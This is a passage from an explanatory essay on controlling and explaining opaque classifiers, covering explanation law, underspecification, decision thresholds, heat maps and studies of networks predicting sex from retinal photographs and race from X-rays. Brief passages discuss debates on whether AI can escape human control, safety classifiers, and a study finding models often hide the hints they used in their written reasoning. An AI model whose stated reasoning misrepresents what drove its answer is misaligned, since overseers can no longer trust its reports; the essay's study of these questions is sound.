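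CK's difficulty was secrecy. The expert's list suggests a scoring formula that the agency could have written down, so her case does not test the hardest version of the problem. The Court decided that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. That helps when the company knows the criterion. If it doesn't, a judge who is shown the weights won't be able to use them either.

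Robbins and the Court also disagree about who should receive an explanation. Robbins thinks the person using the system should receive it, because an applicant who learns that her debts were too high for her income can't tell whether the bank set the limit sensibly. He thinks telling her may serve other good purposes but doesn't put anyone in control of the output. The Court was concerned with the applicant's ability to contest the decision, and reasoned that she can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for it. This reasoning also counts against Walmsley's idea that a right to challenge could replace an explanation, at least for the person the decision affects.

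### Human oversight and the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act adds two duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that banks use to assess creditworthiness. Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to build such a system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its outputs, ignore or reverse them, and guard against trusting the system too readily. An overseer may need to know that a loan network performs badly for self-employed people, but Article 14 doesn't oblige anyone to state the network's general criterion or its reasons for a particular refusal.

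Article 86 is closer to what Robbins has in mind. It applies when someone uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects a person. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR right, which concerns purely automatic decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person has the final say, such as Herbert's rejection of April in the hiring case.

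It is unclear how much a company would have to reveal. An employer might say that the system gave April a low score and that Herbert followed it, which describes the system's role accurately but tells her almost nothing about why she was rejected. If "main elements" includes the facts that lowered her score, the employer must find out what those facts were. Either way, the right concerns a single decision, so an employer could explain it without stating how the system sorts applicants in general. A mole classifier is not on the list of systems to which Article 86 applies, so in this case the law roughly matches Robbins's view of which decisions require reasons.

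In July 2026 the EU changed the dates on which these duties apply by adopting an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law postpones the main obligations for high-risk systems of this type, including Article 14, until 2 December 2027. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the new date applies to uses including creditworthiness assessment and recruitment.

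Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) indicates that the Omnibus kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 for provisions without a date of their own, so the right appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, among others. Companies may well argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027. A loan applicant refused by a computer doesn't have to wait for that question to be settled, because the GDPR remains in force alongside the AI Act, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes clear.

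### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant credit must give her the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot say only that she failed to meet its internal standards or fell short of the required score.

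The reasons given must be the real ones. If a lender uses a scoring system, it can cite only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any of the main reasons for the refusal. It does not have to justify them. The official commentary on the regulation gives the example of a lender that refuses someone because of the age of her car. The lender must tell her so, even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. Robbins would say that she has received an explanation without a justification, but she now knows enough to complain that the reason is a bad one.

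Regulation B requires lenders to state the reasons for an individual decision, but not the general criterion or the weights. A lender with an opaque network has to identify the factors that counted most against each applicant, so its compliance can depend on the accuracy of its explanation method. In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, took the view that a lender is not excused because its algorithm is too complicated or opaque for it to identify the reasons.

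Such a circular is only guidance, and the bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from Regulation B itself, so it does not depend on that guidance. A lender that could not find out why its network rejected an applicant still could not write her an honest notice.

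## How far data, objective and tests fix the criterion

A bank may be unable to say why its network refused someone a loan, but it chose the past loans the network learned from, the loss that training reduced, and the tests the network had to pass. If those choices together determined what the network responds to, the bank would control the network's criterion without being able to state it. Pessimists think the choices do not determine the most important part of the criterion.

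### Why Matthias thinks makers lose control

Matthias thinks it is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they controlled it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. With ordinary products, the maker passes control to the user through an operating manual that describes what the device will do in normal use. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

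Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias gives the example of a group of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a valuable meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach their minimum in the long run, but could not have predicted or prevented that wait. The manufacturer has to permit such errors because they are part of how the lifts learn.

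Unlike the lifts, the mole network stays fixed after training, so it always gives the same photograph the same score, and its designers can test exactly what the clinic will use. But like the lift manufacturer, they have to infer from experiments what the weights have stored.

Matthias doesn't think tests solve this. He says that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't establish who is responsible for one. But a company that makes brake discs also knows only how often they fail, not which ones will, and people still hold it responsible for selling discs that fail too often. The makers of the lung-cancer program chose which kind of mistake would be rarer, though not which patients would get a wrong diagnosis. The brake company has one advantage over them, which is that its engineers know why discs crack and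 so can say when the failure rate will rise.

### The parts of the work that people still do

Humphreys similarly worried that computers were pushing people away from the centre of science, whereas telescopes and other earlier instruments had taken over only some of the observing. As Ratti reconstructs the argument, scientists keep control as long as they can translate what a computer does into the terms of their own discipline and judge it by that discipline's standards. They often can't do this with neural networks, because the computer constructed the internal representations.

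Ratti replies that scientists lose control this way only when they need the translation. A biologist explaining a cancer wants a mechanism, meaning a manageable number of parts and an account of how they act on one another. Machine-learning models tend to predict better when they use more features, but the more parts a model has, the harder it is to see how they fit together. A biologist who only wants to sort tumours doesn't have this problem. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, also tries to explain why scientists are so hopeful about methods that philosophers distrust. Duede holds that opacity makes no difference when scientists can verify an output independently, though it may when they treat the output itself as a claim about the world. As Crooked Timber (2026) points out, physicists had already used some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result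 from many random draws, even though these were inscrutable in practice.

But one of Ratti's own examples of lost control is a network that only had to classify images as cancer or non-cancer, and did so using non-medical information in them. Its opacity still made this error hard to foresee. So limiting the tumour sorter to classification is not enough to keep it under control. People also need to check its results against clinical and laboratory measurements, which have to come from a source other than the data that misled the network.

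Ratti's other reply is that the internal representations are one part of a machine-learning system. People also define the problem, collect and clean the data and decide what counts as good performance, and each of these takes judgment. A "representative" collection of patient data could cover the range of ethnicities or the range of scanner types. "Economical" could mean using few hours of computing, few arithmetic operations or few passes through the data. The aims can also conflict, since records from a poor district may make a collection more representative but less complete. Ratti concludes that scientists have partial control. He adds that the tools also influence the scientists, because biologists who adopt these models tend to shift from explaining towards predicting and classifying, which the models do well.

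This shows that people decide a great deal, but not that their decisions determine the criterion. A designer who requires photographs from ten hospitals makes it harder for the network to rely on one hospital's lighting, but she hasn't chosen which of the remaining criteria the network will learn.

### Requirements and envelopes

Kroll suspects that talk of black boxes excuses designers too easily. If a company trains a model on whatever data it has, without asking what the model should capture, and the model does harm, he would call that malpractice. He recommends that designers work like engineers of aircraft and medical devices, who start from invariants, which are properties that must always hold. For example, if a pilot's control must always move a surface on the wing, the engineers may fit several actuators in case one fails.

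Designers can impose an invariant on a network without knowing its criterion. For example, they can require that the colour of the light never change a verdict, and check this by comparing verdicts on the same moles under yellow and white light. If the network passes, they know one thing it doesn't rely on. But they have to think of the light's colour before they can test for it, and Kroll admits that no audit of inputs and outputs is guaranteed to reveal a system's whole mechanism. He also wants operators to keep measuring a system in use, because the world may change in ways that make the original data misleading.

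*AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) proposes controlling opaque machines by restricting where they work. Robbins takes the idea from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who uses the example of a dishwasher. A humanoid robot at a kitchen sink would constantly encounter things it could not handle, whereas a dishwasher works because engineers built a closed box around a simple mechanism. Robbins thinks people may leave a machine's reasoning opaque if they know its training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries. His safest example is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Even if someone fed it live video from security cameras worldwide, it could only output a legal move, which can't hurt anyone. At the other extreme is a robot that decides which emergency patients to treat first, since it could encounter almost anything and its mistakes could be fatal.

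Robbins seems too quick to count the mole classifier as well enveloped because it accepts only pictures of moles and answers only "malignant" or "not malignant". The network in the running example treats pictures of the same mole differently under yellow and white lamps, though both are acceptable inputs. To keep out the inputs that cause trouble, the designers have to know which differences between pictures affect the network's output, and that is already partial knowledge of its criterion. The envelope has to be narrower when they know less about the criterion. If they don't know which differences matter, they can still be cautious and admit only the camera, lamps and kinds of patient that they tested, but the clinic then has to turn away everyone else.

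### What access to the weights gives designers

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope took a much more optimistic view in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). They were writing mainly about language models and the fear that AI will escape human control, but part of their argument applies to any neural network. They call AI systems "white boxes" because people can observe and change everything inside them, whereas parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments. They add that people also choose everything the system sees, and can reset it and repeat an experiment exactly.

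Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, would like everyone to stop arguing about whether AI models are black or white boxes. He thinks both sides can accept that people can read every weight and adjust it by gradient descent (described in the first section), and that it might still take decades to explain satisfactorily why a language model printed "apple" and not "banana". By contrast, an aeroplane's designers could probably find out fairly soon why it tended to pitch left in thin air. A commenter on the post thought researchers might need less than ten years to build tools that could answer the "apple" question. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, objects that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on".

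Belrose never meant to claim such understanding. In her answer to Byrnes, she explains that people are the AI's "innate reward system" in the sense that they update its circuitry directly with an optimiser. This claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't help the designers of the mole network much. Their optimiser can change every weight, but it changes them to lower the loss, and relying on the lamps lowers the loss almost as well as recognising the disease. Access to the weights lets designers get whatever the loss specifies, but the loss may not specify enough to make the network recognise the disease instead of relying on the lamps.

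Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give this gap more weight in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted. They argue that engineers understand the process that adjusts a system's numbers but not how those numbers produce its behavior. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also writes in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that something very complex that people "can neither fully explain or predict" is happening inside these systems.

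The mole network does not pursue goals or outwit people, as the machines feared in the book do, and it will not resist if the designers retrain it. Growing something also does not rule out controlling it. For thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, farmers saved seed from their best plants and got bigger grains. They also got traits they hadn't selected for, and the designers of a classifier face the same risk.

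### What a test score leaves open

Some arithmetic shows how much room a good test score leaves. Take two classifiers that sort moles into "cancerous" and "benign", each with 95 per cent accuracy on the same 1,000 photographs. Each is wrong about 50 of them. With only two classes, the classifiers give different answers exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If both are wrong about a mole, they give the same wrong answer. So:

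disagreements = (errors of A) + (errors of B) − 2 × (errors they share)

If two classifiers each misclassify 50 of the same 1,000 photographs of moles, both are 95 per cent accurate. They disagree wherever only one of them is wrong. If they make all the same mistakes, they never disagree. If they share no mistakes, they disagree on 100 photographs, or 10 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, they share about 2.5 and disagree on about 95 photographs. Two classifiers with the same excellent score can therefore give different answers for one patient in ten. For those patients, the result depends on which classifier is used, and the score gives no reason to prefer either.

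A high score may also hide complete failure on some kinds of photograph. Let *e* be the share of all test photographs that a classifier gets wrong, and let *q* be the share that belong to some group, such as moles on dark skin. The errors within the group can't outnumber all the errors, so:

error rate within the group ≤ *e* / *q*

If a classifier has an error rate of 5 per cent on a test, its error rate can be as high as 10 per cent on a group that makes up half of the test, and 25 per cent on a group that makes up a fifth. It could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5 per cent or less, such as the 12 photographs in which the lamp and the biopsy disagreed.

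As *q* approaches zero, the inequality becomes uninformative. Suppose every test photograph came from one hospital, and none could have come from another clinic's new camera. For any classifier, a second could give the same answers on every photograph the hospital could produce and the opposite answers on every photograph from the new camera. No test at the hospital could distinguish the two, yet if one classifies 90 per cent of the new photographs correctly, the other classifies only 10 per cent correctly.

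Training is unlikely to produce such a perverse classifier, and designers often have good reasons to expect a network to work in a similar clinic. Those reasons come from what they know about cameras, skin and networks, not from the test score.

### One recipe, many networks

Ordinary training can produce networks that score alike but behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this systematically in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They introduce the problem with a model of an epidemic, where it is easy to see numerically.

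In the simplest such model, each infected person at first infects *b* others a day, and a share *r* of the infected recover each day. Early on, the number of cases grows at the rate *b* − *r*. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.3 in one version of the model, while *b* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.1 in another. (These values are illustrative.) Both versions grow at a rate of 0.2 and fit the first weeks of data equally well. But the largest share of the population infected at one time depends on the ratio *R* = *b* / *r*:

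peak share = 1 − (1 + ln *R*) / *R*

The peak is about 9 per cent of the population in the version with a ratio of 1.67, and 30 per cent in the version with a ratio of 3. A health minister who checked the two versions only against the early data would have no reason to choose one over the other.

D'Amour and colleagues then trained batches of neural networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Within a batch, the networks had almost the same accuracy on the usual test. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in some chosen way. Networks that recognised everyday objects differed much more from one another when the photographs were distorted. Networks that classified skin conditions were nearly equal in overall accuracy but differed more on individual skin types. The random numbers, rather than anyone's choice, determined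 which networks did better or worse on a particular skin type.

These networks are old, and some newer ones cope much better with distorted photographs, but the problem remains because the arithmetic applies to any classifier that people choose by its test score. It also arises with classifiers that aren't opaque. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun studied simple linear rules, like the two-input mole rule, using the records on which journalists had tested COMPAS, the reoffending program. A rule only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one gave over 17 per cent of people a different prediction. For 44 per cent of people, at least one rule that was nearly as good reversed the best rule's prediction. These rules were wrong much more often than 5 per cent of the time, which left more room for disagreement.

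A bank that can state its rule may still have picked it arbitrarily from many that predict equally well. But its managers can read two such rules, see that one penalises people for moving house often, and choose the other. With two opaque networks, they can only compare the results, though this can still be useful. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) worked out how likely a person's result is to change between equally accurate models. They argue that developers should deliberately search these models for a fairer one. A bank could do this with networks whose criteria it didn't know, as long as it had decided which groups to compare.

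### Choosing the errors

Designers have much firmer control over the balance between missed cancers and false alarms. The hypothetical test set from the first section had 50 cancers and 950 benign moles. With one more threshold added, the network's results look like this:

| Threshold | Cancers flagged | Benign moles flagged | F₁ | F₂ | F₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 28 | 14 | **0.61** | 0.58 | 0.57 |
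| 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 0.53 | **0.67** | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 48 | 190 | 0.33 | 0.55 | **0.79** |

The last three columns use a measure that Ratti discusses as an example of a technical choice that depends on people's values. It combines precision, the share of flagged moles that are cancerous, with recall, the share of cancers that the network flags:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

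A larger β gives more weight to recall. At a threshold of 0.5, precision is 40 out of 100 and recall is 40 out of 50, so F₁ is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.53. The highest value in each column is in bold. Someone who sets β at 1 will choose the threshold of 0.7, while someone who sets it at 4 will choose 0.3. Both have calculated correctly, but they disagree about how bad it is to miss a cancer.

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 130 needless biopsies and finds 8 more cancers, or about 16 needless biopsies for each extra cancer found. The change is worth making if missing one cancer is worse than doing that many needless biopsies. To decide this, a clinic needs scores, biopsy results and a view about what matters to patients, but it doesn't need to know what the network responds to.

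This control lasts only as long as the patients resemble those in the test. Suppose the clinic starts screening the general public, and only 5 moles in 1,000 are cancerous. Even if the network is as good as before at recognising both kinds of mole, a threshold of 0.5 will flag about 4 of those 5 cancers and 63 benign moles. About one in 17 flagged moles will be cancerous, compared with two in five in the test. The clinic can predict this change with simple arithmetic, and can choose a new threshold if it doesn't like the result.

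Changing the threshold can't help if the network has been relying on the color of the lamps. In a new clinic where every lamp is white, no threshold would separate the cancers from the other moles, because the scores would no longer rank moles by anything connected with the disease. The designers would have to retrain the network or replace it.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

For some tasks, designers can now start with a criterion people have written. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that classify text according to a policy the operator writes in ordinary language. The model reads the policy and the message together, then produces a label and text setting out its reasoning. The operator can change the rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

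Suppose an online marketplace has a policy that reads, "Remove posts that sell prescription medicines. Allow posts that discuss them." Someone then posts an offer of free blood-pressure tablets. The policy leaves unclear whether giving something away counts as selling. If the model applying the policy allows the post, a manager who disagrees can add "or give away" after "sell" and run the model again. The designers of the mole network have no such written policy to edit.

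But the policy only partly determines the label. The model also relies on what it learned in training about how people sell drugs, including hints, slang and misspelled drug names, and nobody wrote that down. It might treat "message me for a price" as a sale in one dialect and miss the equivalent in another. Its written reasoning may not reveal this. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that when questions contained hints to the answers, one model mentioned the hints in only about a quarter of the cases where it used them.

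Operators can check how much the policy affects the model's decisions by changing it. They could reverse the marketplace's rule, so that it allows sales and removes discussions, and run the same 1,000 posts again. If the model still removes sales, it is following something it learned in training rather than the policy. A model that passes this test may still misread particular words, but the operator knows that editing the policy changes the model's decisions.

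Other systems use the written rules earlier, to make the training data. For the constitutional classifiers that Anthropic described in January 2025, people write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Language models turn the list into many examples, and the designers train a classifier on them. The list fixes the labels, as biopsies do for moles, and the classifier learns its own way of matching them. In January 2026 Anthropic described a newer version that also uses probes. These are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input, and nobody could work out the forbidden list from their weights.

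OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies according to a written policy. Writing a policy for classifying moles is even harder, because dermatologists who can't say what looks suspicious can't write a complete one. A policy suits lending better, because a bank's managers can write that only income, debts and missed payments may count. But if the model also receives the applicant's address, an instruction to ignore it doesn't guarantee that the model will, so the bank would do better to delete the address from the file.

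## The search for the criterion in retinal photographs and X-rays

A designer who doesn't know what her network responds to can try to find out. Two of the best-known attempts concern networks that predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye and others that predict race from an X-ray. Doctors can't tell either from the images, so they couldn't guess what the networks were using just by looking.

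### Sex in a photograph of the retina

The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A photograph of it shows the optic disc, a pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and blood vessels spreading out from the disc. It also shows the macula, the area people use for detailed vision, which has a small pit called the fovea at its centre.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, asked whether such photographs also reveal a patient's risk of heart disease. They trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. In the larger group, the networks estimated age with an average error of 3.26 years, whereas guessing the average age every time would have given an average error of 7.06 years. The networks also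 predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 in both groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

Three years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then came close to it. These clinicians wrote no code and used a commercial service to train a network on 173,819 photographs of 84,743 people. The network's AUROC was 0.93.

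### What AUROC measures

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For the hypothetical mole test set from earlier sections, the curve plots the share of cancers flagged, on the vertical axis, against the share of benign moles flagged, on the horizontal axis, as the classifier's threshold changes. A threshold of 0.7 flags 56 per cent of the cancers and 1.5 per cent of the benign moles, a threshold of 0.5 flags 80 and 6.3 per cent, and a threshold of 0.3 flags 96 and 20 per cent. If straight lines connect these three points to each other and to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the graph, the area underneath is about 0.94.

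The same number has a simpler meaning. Pick one cancerous and one benign mole at random. The AUROC is the chance that the cancerous mole has the higher score:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose a network gives three male eyes scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for "male", and three female eyes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine male-female pairs, only 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. But with a threshold of 0.5 the network gets four of the six eyes right, because it calls the third man a woman and the first woman a man. AUROC measures ranking, so a classifier with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes at a badly chosen threshold.

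Korot and colleagues' network classified 86.5 per cent of eyes correctly in its own test. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where many patients have eye diseases, it classified 78.6 per cent correctly. It got 85.4 per cent right when the fovea was healthy and 69.4 per cent when it was diseased. Korot and colleagues take this as a sign that the fovea matters to the network's classifications.

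That may be so, but the network was trained mostly on healthy volunteers and might do worse on any unfamiliar eye. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that networks trained on eyes with diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels, predicted sex fairly well given how few photographs they were trained on. So disease in the retina doesn't necessarily remove the signal.

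More surprisingly, the network correctly classified 77 per cent of 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade. Whatever it responds to can be present even in photographs where a specialist cannot properly make out the disc, the vessels or the macula.

### How a heat map is made

Researchers often begin looking for a criterion with a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that contributed most to the output. A common method, Grad-CAM, was designed for networks that slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a coarse grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of a late layer in five steps:

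1. Run the picture through the network, and keep the feature maps and the score for the predicted class, say "male".
2. Calculate the slope of that score for every number in every feature map, as training does with the loss for every weight.
3. Average the slopes within each feature map to get a weight for that map.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the maps together square by square, and replace negative totals with zero.
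5. Stretch the resulting grid over the picture and colour it.

For any one square, with *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on as the values of the feature maps there and *w*₁, *w*₂ as their weights:

heat = max(0, *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …)

Suppose there are two feature maps of four squares each. The first has 4 in the top left square and 0 in the others. The second has 1 in the top left, 3 in the bottom right and 0 in the rest. If their weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the top left square of the heat map gets (0.5 × 4) − (0.2 × 1), or 1.8. The bottom right gets −0.6, which becomes zero, so the heat map has one hot square, at the top left.

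That 1.8 does not depend on what the filters detect. Suppose the filter behind the value of 4 responds to dark rings in one network and to thick vessels in another. If the numbers are the same, the two heat maps are identical. A person looking at either map would learn that something at the top left raised the score, but would have to guess what it was.

The location of the hot spots on a heat map can alone expose some shortcuts. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* recommends heat maps for checking that a network relies on plausible structures, such as vessels, rather than artefacts. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, give the example of the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray, which a network may use instead of signs of pneumonia. A hot spot on the marker would reveal this. The yellow lamps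 in the mole example are harder to detect, because their light falls on both the mole and the skin around it. A heat map centred on the mole might reassure a dermatologist even if the network was using the colour of the light instead of signs of disease.

### What doctors make of the maps

Doctors have had trouble using heat maps even on data they know well. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to predict sex from electrocardiograms, traces of the heart's electrical activity. They made heat maps of the traces with Grad-CAM and asked doctors whether the highlighted parts matched features they recognised. From the answers, the researchers concluded that the maps gave doctors no meaningful information and were not useful in the clinic.

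Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues got better ratings, though for a different kind of task, in *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* (2026). Their network names diseases from cross-sectional scans of the retina, and was right about 92 per cent of the time on scans from a separate eye institute. An ophthalmologist and an AI specialist first screened 100 heat maps from each of several methods. Then 21 specialists scored the three remaining methods on a five-point scale for how well the marked area agreed with the network's diagnosis.

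The highest ratings went to TRAST, a method that Maliagkani and colleagues had devised. It compares the network's internal representation of each patch of the scan with its representation of the whole scan, and marks the patches that differ most. Unlike Grad-CAM, it doesn't use the gradients of the diagnosis score, so it marks whatever is unusual in the scan. In a diseased eye that will often be the damaged area, and a specialist will approve of the map whether or not the damage led to the diagnosis.

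Maliagkani and colleagues say that the ratings measure clinical plausibility, not how the network works, and that different methods can produce very different maps for the same prediction. When a network predicts sex from a retinal photograph, doctors can't judge even the plausibility of a map, since none of them knew where the difference should be.

### Fourteen hypotheses about the retina

Poplin and colleagues made heat maps too, but from separate networks that were weaker than the ones that scored 0.97. Ophthalmologists looked at 100 photographs with their maps, without knowing what each network was predicting. The maps for sex mostly marked the optic disc. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* supports this, as its networks did best on photographs centred on the disc and worst on those of the edge of the retina. But the disc's size, brightness, border and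 vessels could each differ between men and women.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used heat maps only as a source of guesses. They trained a network to predict sex from photographs of healthy eyes, and it reached AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two batches not used in training. The heat maps marked the optic disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. They also altered photographs little by little to raise the network's score for one sex. Making an eye "more male" added thick tubes that looked like blood vessels and sharpened the edge of the disc, while making it "more female" faded the disc.

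These pictures suggested that vessels and discs are more prominent in men, and Delavari and colleagues turned this idea into 14 claims they could test by measurement. For example, they used software to trace the vessels in a photograph and calculated what share of the retina the vessels covered. They divided lengths by the distance between the disc and the fovea where necessary, because cameras differ in how much of the eye they capture.

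In 100 new photographs, nine of the 14 measurements differed between men and women as predicted. Delavari and colleagues tested these nine on 400 other photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and five of the differences remained. In male eyes the network of vessels had more nodes, more branches and a greater total length. Vessels also covered more of the upper quarter of the retina on the temple side, and the ring around the disc was darker.

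The second round was needed because two differences found in the first shrank sharply. An effect size is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. For the number of branches, it fell from 1.07 in the first round to 0.27 in the second. For the share of the whole retina that vessels cover, it fell from 0.59 to 0.007, which is almost no difference. The published probabilities also appear to come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. On the stricter two-sided test, the results for total length and for the upper quarter would probably have missed the usual 5 per cent standard.

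Other researchers had instead measured features that eye doctors already knew about. A team led by Yamashita put vessel angles and similar measurements into a regression, a formula that adds up weighted features like the two-input mole rule. Korot and colleagues give its AUROC as 0.78 on 111 photographs. Delavari and colleagues object that the team tried about 40 measurements on the same photographs without correcting for this. At the 5 per cent standard, about two of 40 unrelated measurements would pass by chance. Delavari and colleagues add that nobody knows whether the networks use these features.

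*Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* reports that a later regression identified sex correctly for 80.4 per cent of eyes, but it still describes the known features as insufficient.

### How much the five features explain

Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach people what they had found. They asked 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs to look at 100 pairs, each with one male and one female eye, and choose the male. The ophthalmologists got 51.6 per cent right and the others 52.0, so neither group did reliably better than guessing. Everyone then spent about 15 minutes on a short presentation about the features and 50 practice pairs with the right answers marked. After this training, the ophthalmologists got 65.9 per cent right and the others 66.2. As with chick sexing, professional experience gave no advantage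 once someone had pointed out what to look for.

AUROC measures how often a classifier would pick the male eye from a random pair of one male and one female eye. People were given the same task, so their scores can be compared with the networks', but only roughly, because the scores come from different sets of photographs.

| Who or what told male eyes from female | Training | AUROC, or share of pairs right |
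|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues' networks | 1,779,020 photographs | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues' network | 173,819 photographs | 0.93 |
| Regression on hand-chosen features | 111 photographs | 0.78 |
| Delavari and colleagues' network | 3,306 photographs | 0.66 and 0.73 on two tests |
| Ophthalmologists before training | none for this task | 0.52 |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 15 minutes | 0.66 |

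Delavari and colleagues note that people ended up about level with their network, and think this is consistent with people having taken over everything the network knew. It is consistent with that, but the effect sizes suggest some caution. If a measurement follows a bell curve of the same width in men and women, its AUROC depends only on its effect size *d*:

AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The number of nodes had the largest effect size of the five features, 0.30, which alone would put about 58 per cent of pairs in the right order. If all five features were independent, the best combination would reach about 65 per cent. But nodes, branches and total length measure much the same thing, so the true figure is probably nearer 60.

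People scored a little higher than that. They may have learned something else from the practice pairs, where they saw the right answer 50 times. Nobody received only the presentation or only the practice, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show that the network relies on the same features. The measurements compare male eyes with female eyes, which can differ in ways that the network ignores.

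Even if the five features were this network's whole criterion, they would explain only a weak classifier. Its AUROC was far below the 0.97 of Poplin and colleagues' networks, which learned from about 540 times as many photographs. Measured crudely, the trained ophthalmologists got about a third of the way from guessing to 0.97. Ipek Oruç, who supervised the work, told the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute that the remaining errors suggest differences nobody has discovered yet. Korot and colleagues are less hopeful, and suspect that networks combine tiny variations across so many pixels that people may never match them.

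### Race in an X-ray

In *Reading Race*, a 2021 preprint, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues set out to explain why networks that read medical scans had worked less well for some racial groups than for others. Radiologists cannot readily tell a patient's race from a scan, and nobody had expected that a network could. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues published the journal version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, in 2022.

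The researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social, political and legal category and not a biological one. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUROC for identifying Black patients was between 0.95 and 0.99. It stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 when they trained a network on one collection and tested it on another, so a quirk of a single hospital, like the yellow lamps, cannot explain the result. The networks also worked on X-rays of the hand (0.91) and the neck (0.92), and less well on mammograms (0.82 to 0.84).

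Banerjee and colleagues also took a network trained only to find disease, kept its weights fixed, and replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race from what the earlier layers computed. The new layer predicted race with an AUROC of 0.86. The original network therefore contained information about race without having been trained to find it, although this doesn't prove that its diagnoses depended on that information. Banerjee and colleagues warn that if the diagnoses did depend on it, and the network misclassified every Black patient, "radiologists would not be able to tell" from the same images.

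They went through the obvious explanations one at a time:

- **Build.** Body mass index, which relates weight to height, predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55 at best.
- **Breast tissue.** The density of the breast reached 0.54 on its own and 0.61 together with age.
- **Disease.** Some illnesses are more common among Black patients, but the disease labels alone reached just 0.61 and 0.57 in two collections.
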